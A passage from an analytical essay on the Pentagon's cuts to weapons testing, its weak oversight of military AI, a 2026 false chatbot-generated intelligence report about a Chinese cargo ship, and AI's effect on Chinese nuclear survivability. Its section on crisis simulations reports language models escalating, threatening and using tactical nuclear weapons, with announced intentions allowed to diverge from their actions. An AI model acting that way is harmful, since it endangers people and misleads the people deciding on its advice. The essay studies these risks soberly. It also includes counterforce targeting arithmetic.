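Other sources give different starting numbers. The Washington Times (2025) reported 82 civilians and 12 military staff at the time of the order, while the letter to Hegseth gives 126 authorised civilian posts. In all of these counts, the order left 30 civilians. GAO counted 59 posts cut by the order, 15 of which had returned by January 2026.

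The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. GAO says several factors contributed, so the job cuts may not explain the whole reduction. Even with the shorter list, there were nearly four programmes for each civilian post in January 2026, compared with three before the cut. Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the order had stopped work on the contract with the institute that stored it.

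Much of the new equipment may never reach the Pentagon's testing office. The services can buy through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, and in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts using it. Its staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid realistic trials.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Its evidence about risk comes largely from the office's own staff, who have an interest in its size. Nobody has publicly traced a particular weapon's failure to the cut, and it is probably too early to expect that. By the end of July 2026, however, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, so outsiders will find it harder to notice such failures. The removal affects rivals as well as taxpayers, because Chinese planners who could once read that an American system performed poorly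 now have to rely mostly on speeches and budget requests.

### Three people for 378 uses of AI

The Pentagon has a separate set of rules for AI, which it calls responsible AI. In 2020 it adopted ethical principles, in 2021 it added six "tenets" on matters such as oversight and monitoring, and in 2022 it listed 64 tasks for carrying them out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined what had happened to these commitments. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. At that point, the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

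GAO also surveyed officials on ten projects. *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes several of them. The Army wants its next infantry fighting vehicle to have sensors that spot enemy drones, the Navy is adding automatic target recognition to uncrewed boats, and the Marine Corps is trying out AI agents for small units that have lost contact with headquarters.

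Six of the ten officials said they had identified risks in using their systems in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This is partly good news, because a team can act on a risk it has found. It is more worrying that four said their project's requirements did not follow the tenets and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials are too few to represent 378 uses.

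Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo rather than a formal department instruction. The Barrier Removal Board can therefore waive them. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up that board and, since August 2025, has also overseen the AI office responsible for the tenets.

The Pentagon originally argued that responsible AI would speed adoption, because soldiers are quicker to use a system they trust. By that reasoning, testing helps AI spread, but Hegseth's memo classes it as a blocker.

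### Five reasons to hurry

Congress usually gives the Pentagon two years to commit research money and three for most equipment, and an office that fails to spend its budget may get less next time. Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis, that governments mostly choose from options their organisations have already prepared. Spending deadlines make this more likely. The Replicator drone programme used the services' existing money and contracts to move fast. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that most of the hundreds of drones Replicator delivered were Switchblades. They cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine because of limits in their initial testing. Steckler thinks pressure to spend plausibly contributed to the choice.

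Officers also think about their careers. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, wrote in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that each military organisation has an "essence", its dominant group's idea of what it exists to do, and that people advance by serving it. In Army aviation the essence is flying helicopters. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache helicopters with an ageing drone, the Shadow, which was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Units began deploying without their Shadows. The Army kept the arrangement until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and was still publishing papers praising it months after announcing that it would end. Steckler served in one of these squadrons, which the Army named its top aviation battalion in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. He blames a culture that promotes people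 who report success. The January memo changes what officers have to report success at but leaves that culture in place.

Delay is also easier to see than a fault that nobody has looked for. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, flew in 2013, a year after the contract, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, and that six-year wait was visible to everyone. Reuters reported that during a Navy trial off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Without the trial, the programme would have looked healthier that month. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), observed that armed forces can seldom test their ideas because wars are rare, and he expected civilian leaders to step in and force corrections. In 2025, the Pentagon's civilian leaders instead intervened to cut testing staff.

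James Kurth's "Why We Buy the Weapons We Do" (1973) observed that large aerospace firms tended to receive a new contract just as an old production line was running down, whatever the strategic need. This pattern fits AI less well, because some new suppliers have no old production line to protect. SpektreWorks, which built a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, may have had as few as fifteen employees. An AI company's advantage over the buyer comes more from knowing how it trained a model and where the model tends to fail. Steckler thinks the officers who chose Replicator's drones may have lacked technical expertise. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged federal agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. Without such records, buyers have to rely more on what the seller tells them.

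Finally, testers can show that a drone gets lost when someone jams its signals, but they cannot refute the argument that a rival such as China is ahead. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) describes how groups that gain from military expansion back each other's programmes and justify them to the public with exaggerated threats. The Air Force's missile forecasts supported its requests in much the same way in the 1950s. One of Hegseth's seven projects, Agent Network, is developing AI agents to help run battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A tester who asks for three more months to examine it may hear that China will not wait, and the intelligence that might show whether China is ahead is usually secret or doesn't exist.

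Most of these theories predict that military organisations will resist new things, and Steckler found plenty of resistance. In his account, the Pentagon is slow to adopt a new method and then reluctant to give it up. This may be why its leaders measure speed. They cannot inspect hundreds of projects, they know that delay is common, and a monthly ranking is a simple way to fight it. But subordinates then have a reason to produce whatever the ranking counts. Fortune (2026) quotes the under secretary, Emil Michael, saying that AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. The saved hours are easy to count, but an error in the report may go unnoticed until lawmakers have relied on it.

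### The interceptors of 2002

The United States has already tried fielding a major weapon first and testing it properly later. In December 2002, six months after the country left the ABM Treaty, President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to have interceptors against long-range missiles in service by 2004. Each interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" that must hit a warhead in space. The kill vehicle had hit its target in five of eight tests, under heavily scripted conditions. In the third failure, six days before Bush's announcement, it did not separate from its rocket.

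Officials argued that some defence was better than none, since North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. The administration also sought an exemption from the law on operational testing, but dropped the idea after objections in Congress. The first interceptors went into silos in Alaska in July 2004. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to launch.

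Interceptors then hit their targets in three tests between 2006 and 2008. A newer kill vehicle failed both of its tests in 2010, after the Pentagon had begun putting it into silos. Repairing and retesting it cost far more than the original trials would have. The Pentagon did not test the system against a target as fast as an intercontinental missile until 2017. By the end of 2023, interceptors had hit their targets in a little over half of about 20 attempts.

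Supporters can fairly say that the United States had a partial defence by the time North Korea tested intercontinental missiles in 2017. Engineers also learned from the early interceptors. But the threat took 15 years to mature, which would have left time to prove the design before building dozens of copies.

Russian and Chinese planners could not assume that American missile interceptors would fail. When Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons in 2018, he described them as a response to American missile defences and to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, though he may have wanted some of them anyway. An unproven weapon, like the thousands of drones announced under the Pentagon's Replicator programme, can alarm a rival about as much as a proven one while giving its owner less protection.

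### The case for moving faster

Steckler mainly complains that the Pentagon moves too slowly. He identifies eight barriers to military AI. Small drones cannot carry much computing power, and American firms depend on Chinese parts. The other six are military culture, bureaucratic procedure, politics, testing, the work of fitting new systems into units, and the need for human approval before anyone uses force. The Army, for example, took 12 years to replace its fitness test. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Ordering such an organisation to hurry may only bring it up to a reasonable pace.

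Slow testing has also kept useful weapons from troops. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, cites early laser-guided bombs in Vietnam, which were effective before they were widely available. She blames the delay on long testing cycles, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, goes further, arguing that shortages push America's adversaries into choices that make their weapons more lethal than those of well-funded Western forces. He draws partly on strike data for the Lancet, a Russian attack drone.

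Ukraine provides the best evidence that early fielding can be a form of testing. Before 2022 it took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system there, and now it can take as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that when a new drone fails, "we simply stop using it." This nearly meets the definition of operational testing, because the intended users try the drone against a real enemy who is trying to jam it, and they have no reason to flatter the manufacturer.

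The method works because a war is already under way, the drones are cheap, and a pilot can see at once when one misses. An invented example shows how much the first condition matters. Suppose a drone fleet will serve for five years and has a 30 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would make it useless in battle. A six-month trial would find the fault and let engineers fix it, but the fleet would be unavailable until the trial ended. Without the trial, nobody would discover the fault until war came. The table gives the chance that war comes within the five years and the fleet is available and working when it does.

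| Risk of war each month | With the trial | Without the trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per cent | 39 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 53 per cent | 70 per cent |

Running the trial and skipping it are equally good policies when the monthly risk of war is between 5 and 6 per cent, or roughly even odds of war within a year. A government that expects war that soon should skip the trial. In his memo, Hegseth tells staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war" but doesn't estimate how likely war is, so he assumes the condition that would justify his advice.

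The third condition is also absent for software that advises commanders. Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition project, has grown into a targeting system. An official told reporters that it raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and then to 5,000 after the addition of Anthropic's language model, Claude. If 1 per cent of the targets were wrong, errors would rise from less than one a day to 50, and staff would have far less time to examine each target. A wrong target looks like any other on the screen, just as a false report about a Chinese cargo ship looked like any other report in 2026.

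War on the Rocks, a defence journal, points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. This bias grows when the output is fluent and precise. The journal also warns that operators will stop trusting a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. Steckler also wants to keep testing, but in a modernised form, alongside simpler purchasing, more technical staff and more tolerance of failed experiments. He would match the amount of testing to a weapon's cost and danger, with years of trials for an advanced fighter and quick field tests for a cheap drone.

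### Can a supplier act as a brake?

In 2018 Google decided not to renew its Maven contract after thousands of its employees protested. The project continued without Google, and in 2025 the company dropped its ban on AI for weapons. Hegseth's memo tried to prevent such refusals by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

Anthropic was in a stronger position than Google had been. In early 2026 it was the only company whose frontier models the Pentagon had cleared for its most highly classified networks, and the American military had reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

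The Pentagon objected that Congress and the courts should decide what is lawful, rather than a private company. Commanders cannot plan around a tool whose maker might withdraw permission during a war, and voters cannot remove a company's executives. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that choose targets without human involvement. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

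War on the Rocks reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had cleared eight companies for those networks without a matching increase in the staff or facilities to evaluate their models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the limits Anthropic had asked for, and both faced criticism and resignations. Anthropic's refusal restricted the use of its own product but did not stop the Pentagon from getting similar software elsewhere. A supplier can probably slow a defence ministry only while it is hard to replace, and Anthropic was hard to replace for a few months. Its refusal did make public a dispute that might otherwise have stayed inside a contract negotiation.

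Part of that dispute was about how reliably the models can tell a legitimate target from something else, which tests could help to establish. Neither side was a neutral judge, because Anthropic had a reputation to protect and the Pentagon wanted the software. The testing office was set up to settle such questions, but by then it had lost half its civilian posts.

### Pressures on Chinese officers

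Much less is known about testing in China, because no auditor publishes reports on Chinese weapons as GAO does on American ones. Some of the same pressures are probably stronger there. Xi Jinping has set a modernisation target for 2027, the army's centenary, and officers need the party hierarchy's approval to be promoted. China has also not fought a major war since 1979, so faults have had longer to go unnoticed.

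Corruption makes this worse, because bribes, like haste, can let a bad weapon pass inspection. In July 2023 the department that buys the Chinese military's equipment asked the public to report irregular bidding dating back to October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that period, lost his post as defence minister three months later, and the Communist Party expelled him in 2024 for taking bribes.

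In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed journal articles by Chinese specialists and found worries about poor data, weak testing and whether commanders could trust the results. It isn't clear whether such articles influence what the Chinese military buys, but they suggest that its systems may be less capable than parades and speeches imply. American officials who cite China's progress as a reason to hurry have little means of checking this.

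According to Steckler, Chinese soldiers are also reportedly training to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. If the Pentagon fields AI before its testers have found such weaknesses, American troops may first learn of them from a Chinese attack.

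## The Chinese cargo ship of 2026: a false AI-assisted report and a boarding operation

AI can mislead troops even without enemy interference. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

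Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Some later accounts date the incident to 26 September, eight days after CNN published, perhaps because a famous Soviet false alarm happened on that date in 1983.

### From the manifest to the aircraft

The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, which runs the American military's commando units, asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii on the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence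 report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, only two of whom described the boarding party. It could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The chatbot's origin may matter little, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as the Hindustan Times reported. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* reports that a defence official later said the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

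Many outlets repeated CNN's account, so their reports add no independent confirmation. They also differ on details. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst combined the public and secret material and fed it to the chatbot. That would mean the analyst had at least handled the evidence, whereas if the chatbot searched the databases itself, the analyst may never have read the intercepts. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its commercial voyage, but gives no source.

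### Where the checks failed

The analyst had the first and easiest chance to catch the error, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest. Automation bias would explain why this didn't happen. The chatbot gave a definite answer to a tedious question, and checking it would have meant redoing the work it was meant to save. Pressure to publish quickly would also explain it, and intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased that pressure. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that outsiders don't know which checks the analyst or anyone else applied before the report circulated.

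Experiments have shown how strong automation bias can be. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, students using it noticed the problem about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about two-thirds followed it, even though their instruments contradicted it.

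Experience with AI may not quickly correct this overreliance. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice from a person or an AI and let them change their answers. People with almost no knowledge of AI were slightly reluctant to take its advice. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public rather than intelligence analysts, but the result fits a concern from CNN's sources that young analysts are used to these tools and question them too little, as relayed in Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*.

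The second use of AI made the error harder for others to spot. It put the finding into a format that, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, military decision-makers are used to trusting. A commander who had seen the chat might have asked who had read the manifest.

A neater report shouldn't have increased anyone's confidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 ships in every 100,000 carry nuclear weapons components, and a chatbot flags all 10 but also wrongly flags one innocent ship in 1,000. About 100 of the 110 flagged ships are then innocent, so the chance that a flagged ship has the components is only 9 per cent, and asking an AI to write up the finding doesn't change that. Checking each flagged ship against separate evidence, with the same error rate, would rule out nearly all the innocent ships and raise the chance to 99 per cent.

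American intelligence agencies have long required analysts to describe the quality of their sources. But CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different rules, with no single standard for verifying the output. The agencies were warier at first. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reported that they thought people should treat the technology like a "crazy, drunk friend". By 2026, as the push for adoption accelerated, more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used the department's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil.

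The last check worked, but nobody has publicly explained why officials made it. If someone always re-examines the intelligence before a boarding, the military had a dependable safeguard, though a very late one. If the check happened only because one official felt uneasy, the next false report may get through. One of CNN's sources said similar AI errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

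Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for inspectors general to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They also cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data before an American strike in Minab, Iran. Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) describes the target as a school and puts the deaths at nearly 200. CNN had reported earlier that commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. If that is right, better software alone would not have prevented the strike, because the commanders had already been warned.

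### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Military computers produced dangerous false reports long before chatbots existed. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow received a satellite report of one American missile launch, then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he later said he had not been certain.

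| | November 1979 | September 1983 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the error | Test data in the live warning system | Sunlight reflecting off high clouds | A chatbot's misidentification of a ship's cargo |
| Who doubted it | Officers at the warning centre | Petrov | Officials reviewing the intelligence |
| Grounds for doubt | The satellites and radars had detected nothing | Five missiles were too few for a first strike, and the system was new | The underlying intelligence did not support the report |
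| Time taken | About six minutes | A few minutes | Unknown, but the operation was already under way |

The officers in 1979 had separate evidence to consult. Petrov had very little at first, because ground radars could not yet have seen the missiles, so he relied mostly on judging whether the report made sense. It described an attack with only five missiles, which would have been an implausible way to start a nuclear war. The same test would have been less useful in 2026, because the false report was plausible. Someone smuggling nuclear components might well put them on one cargo ship, and Washington said it was fighting the war to keep nuclear weapons from Iran.

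Petrov also had the advantage of distrusting his equipment, which the Soviet Union had rushed into service. An analyst who has used a chatbot every day for a year, mostly with good results, is less likely to distrust it.

The people handling the ship report, however, probably had far more time than a missile warning allows. A missile crosses the world in about half an hour, while a cargo ship covers roughly 30 kilometres in an hour. They may have worried that the ship would reach port, but they almost certainly had time to read the manifest before sending up aircraft.

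A warning from Petrov's centre in 1983 would not have launched Soviet missiles by itself, and his superiors could have waited for radar data, so some accounts overstate his role when they make him the only person who could have prevented a nuclear war. The stakes were also lower in 2026. A mistaken boarding would have been a serious provocation, but both governments would still have had many chances to stop before a war.

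### Language models in simulated crises

The chatbot in the ship case supplied false information, and people decided how to respond. Researchers have also tested what language models do when the models make the decisions themselves.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios: a peaceful start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated at least some of the time, even from the peaceful start, and their countries tended to build up arms against each other. The worst escalation came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training; its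 output gave "We have it! Let's use it" as the reason for one nuclear strike. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and companies would not offer that version as an adviser.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) is a fairer test because it compares how language models and 214 national security experts, working in teams, responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on what to do, but they differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a team's discussion, the imaginary experts agreed with each other far too readily. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. A staff that used such a model to simulate a rival's debates could therefore miss the dissent that might lead the rival to hold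 back.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) found that five models gave meaningfully different advice when asked the same question more than once or in different words. An analyst who asks only once won't notice that the advice varies.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, every model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Euronews (2026) reported that the models almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons. In 95 per cent of the games, at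 least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon, which is designed for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands.

Two of Payne's results are relevant to the cargo ship. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no time limit but escalated much further when it faced a deadline. Payne also built in random accidents that made some moves more severe than the model had chosen, and at least one occurred in 86 per cent of the games. A mistaken boarding would be an accident of this kind, because the rival would see armed men on its ship and have to guess whether the boarding was deliberate.

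It is hard to say how much these simulations reveal about real commands. There were only twenty-one games, developers have since replaced all three models, and a model that orders a missile launch is not harmed by retaliation. The models may also have learned from novels and films to end a story about a nuclear crisis with nuclear war. Real leaders have allies, lawyers and frightened staff around them, and most can wait a day before acting. The simulations still give a reason to be careful about asking a chatbot for military options, but they left out the failure that occurred in 2026, when a human reader accepted a false report. A more useful experiment would give intelligence staff a mixture of true and false AI-written reports under time pressure and count how many false ones they caught.

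### An error or a security dilemma?

Misreading a manifest is an ordinary error, and American intelligence has made a very similar one without AI. In 1993, American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. Washington refused to apologise, and the episode caused lasting resentment in China. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster", and chatbots can also produce more of these mistakes.

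Rivalry with China may also have contributed to the 2026 error. If the analyst didn't check because of haste, some of that haste came from the Pentagon's fear of falling behind China.

The danger of a real security dilemma would have begun after the boarding. If the troops had found ordinary machine parts and American officials had blamed a chatbot, Chinese officials might not have believed them. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Washington blamed outdated maps, and Beijing rejected that explanation. China might reasonably have responded to the boarding by sending warships to escort its merchant vessels. An American analyst who then saw a cargo ship sailing towards Iran with a naval escort could have concluded that the cargo was sensitive. Both governments would have been protecting themselves, and both would have had better evidence than before that the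 other was hostile.

This would have been a limited self-fulfilling prophecy. By acting on a belief that China was an active enemy in the Gulf, Americans could have made that belief truer. The belief that the ship carried nuclear components would have stayed false, and a search would have exposed the mistake within hours.

A navy also has reason to be ready to board suspect ships. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that American special forces had boarded a ship the month before and seized cargo with possible military uses on its way from China to Iran. The suspicion in 2026 therefore had some basis, and smugglers have little to fear from a navy that never acts on such intelligence. The earlier boarding did not start a war, which is a reason to treat the claim that the false report "almost started a war" as one anonymous source's opinion. However, an official who accepts the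 deterrence model has as much reason to want accurate reports as one who accepts the spiral model, because boarding the wrong ship would not deter smugglers and would make the next accusation harder to believe.

Chinese commentators used the episode to argue for cooperation. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University, who blamed American "strategic anxiety" for making safeguards more urgent and said the two countries could manage such crises without sharing algorithms or military models. The US-China channel for AI incidents, announced a week after CNN's story, might help. But if an American official used it to explain a mistaken boarding, the most convincing proof of an honest mistake would be the chatbot's answer and the intercepts behind it, and showing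 those to Beijing would reveal how the United States listens to Chinese shipping.

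## China's nuclear missiles and the fear of American AI

The report about the Chinese cargo ship was dangerous because a chatbot made an error, but Chinese military researchers also worry about American AI that works correctly. China's second-strike capability depends partly on truck-mounted missiles, which are hard to find once they leave their bases. Software that could reliably find the trucks would weaken that capability, whether or not the United States ever planned to attack.

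### What Chinese researchers have written

On 23 November 2026, the New York Times published its correspondent Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. According to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), the main fear in these studies is that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could shorten the American process for deciding whether to use nuclear weapons from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

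The 90 seconds come from a hypothetical scenario, and Lautier points out in *IA et nucléaire* that nobody has shown that the United States can do this. China would also have more than 90 seconds' warning, because an American missile would still need about half an hour to arrive.

Faster decisions matter mostly against moving targets. Suppose a missile truck averages 40 kilometres an hour, and the United States needs 30 minutes to decide and its missile takes another 30 to arrive. By then the truck could be anywhere within 40 kilometres. If the decision takes 90 seconds, the distance falls to 21 kilometres, and the area where the truck might be shrinks by more than 70 per cent. That still leaves nearly 1,400 square kilometres, far more than one warhead could cover. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that China fears an almost immediate strike on any weapon that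 leaves its hiding place, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese account of the review.

Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a 2018 report by two scholars at Tsinghua University. They argued that AI could do harm without finding every missile, because making retaliation less credible would be enough. They expected frightened countries to respond with more dangerous weapons and perhaps unsafe AI. But they thought that stronger silos could protect a second strike, and that better reconnaissance might help governments that distrust each other by giving them more credible information.

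Saalman adds that Chinese academic work on this subject draws on Western writing, particularly about American systems. Some of the fear may therefore have started in the United States. An American company's optimistic claim about its tracking software could reappear in a Chinese journal as evidence of a threat.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, also reviewed more than 100 Chinese articles but found little discussion of escalation. Most articles were about using AI to speed up China's own "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Wang and colleagues used publications with military ties from January 2024 to July 2025, while Buckley's sample included civilian researchers. The RAND team couldn't tell whether military writers lacked interest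 in escalation, left it to civilians or discussed it only in secret journals.

Neither review shows what Xi Jinping believes. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports that the Times had no official statement from Beijing. Chinese specialists clearly have this worry, but outsiders don't know how much it has influenced purchases by the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles.

### From finding a launcher to destroying it

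American analysts looking for China's mobile missile launchers have to search a country about the size of the United States for vehicles the length of a large lorry. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they produce more images than people can examine. Image-recognition software can go through all of them, compare today's picture of a valley with yesterday's, and flag a new fuel truck outside a tunnel. Other software can match the truck with intercepted radio signals and direct the next satellite to the right area. Project Maven began as a simpler version of this.

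Submarines are harder to find. Light and radio waves don't travel far in seawater, so navies mostly listen for them. AI could pick the sound of a quiet submarine out of the noise of shipping and waves, or combine faint readings from many cheap sensors, but it cannot recover a sound that never reached a sensor. Chinese experts disagree about how well remote sensing works under water, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*.

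China can also make the search harder by giving its submarines longer-range missiles. In July 2026 it fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific from a submarine. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, believe it was a JL-2, which cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China. The Pentagon thinks China has already replaced its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3. A submarine with longer-range missiles can stay near the Chinese coast, where friendly ships and aircraft can protect it, and avoid passing American sensors on the way to the open ocean.

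Finding every launcher would not be enough to destroy a missile force. An attacker has to detect each launcher, recognise that it isn't a decoy, keep track of it and get a weapon there before it moves, and then the weapon has to work. If each of these five steps succeeds about 96 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the attack destroys 80 per cent of the launchers. If AI makes detection perfect but changes nothing else, the figure rises only to 84 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, the attacker would have to improve all five steps to about 98 per cent. The attacker must also hit nearly all the launchers at once, because those that survive will start firing.

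Tracking mobile launchers may not matter much in peacetime, because Russia and China keep them in garrisons whose locations are known, according to *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by a blogger writing as pimpale. Tracking starts to matter when a crisis makes China send its launchers out. American satellites would detect them leaving, and Washington might mistake the precaution for the start of an attack. If Chinese leaders avoid this by keeping the launchers in their garrisons, the launchers remain where they are easiest to hit.

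### A doubling with no visible cause

A small improvement in an attack can greatly increase the force a defender needs. Suppose a country has 300 launchers, each with one warhead, and believes that 60 survivors would be enough to deter an attack. If an attack would destroy 80 per cent of the launchers, 60 would survive. If better tracking raised the losses to 90 per cent, only 30 would survive, and the country would need 600 launchers for 60 to survive.

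The rival's satellites photograph 300 new launchers. The cause is better software in the rival's own intelligence agencies, which doesn't appear in the pictures, and many of the officials who see them may never have heard of that software. To them, a country that had been content with 300 launchers has doubled its force for no apparent reason. They will probably conclude that it has become more ambitious and ask for more weapons to cover the new targets, as McNamara did in 1961.

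Missile defences strengthen the effect. The United States has 44 interceptors, and the blogger puts their accuracy at 55 per cent. The table assumes the interceptors work independently of one another and the defender spreads them as evenly as possible over the incoming warheads.

| Share of the force destroyed | Survivors out of 300 | Launchers needed for 60 survivors | Warheads from the original 300 that get past the interceptors |
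| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 per cent | 60 | 300 | 36 |
| 90 per cent | 30 | 600 | 10 |
| 95 per cent | 15 | 1,200 | 1 or 2 |

Going from 80 to 90 per cent halves the number of survivors but cuts the number of warheads that arrive by more than two-thirds. A missile defence that could do little against a full attack becomes useful against the missiles that survive a first strike. Real interceptors would probably do worse, because missiles can release decoys. The targeted country doesn't know which row of the table applies, since the attacker keeps its tracking ability secret, and a cautious planner might prepare for the last one.

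The Tsinghua scholars suggested deceiving or attacking the enemy's sensors, as well as building more launchers. Decoys cost less than missiles. They might also alarm a rival less, but only if the rival knows they are decoys, which would defeat their purpose.

### A buildup older than the fear of AI

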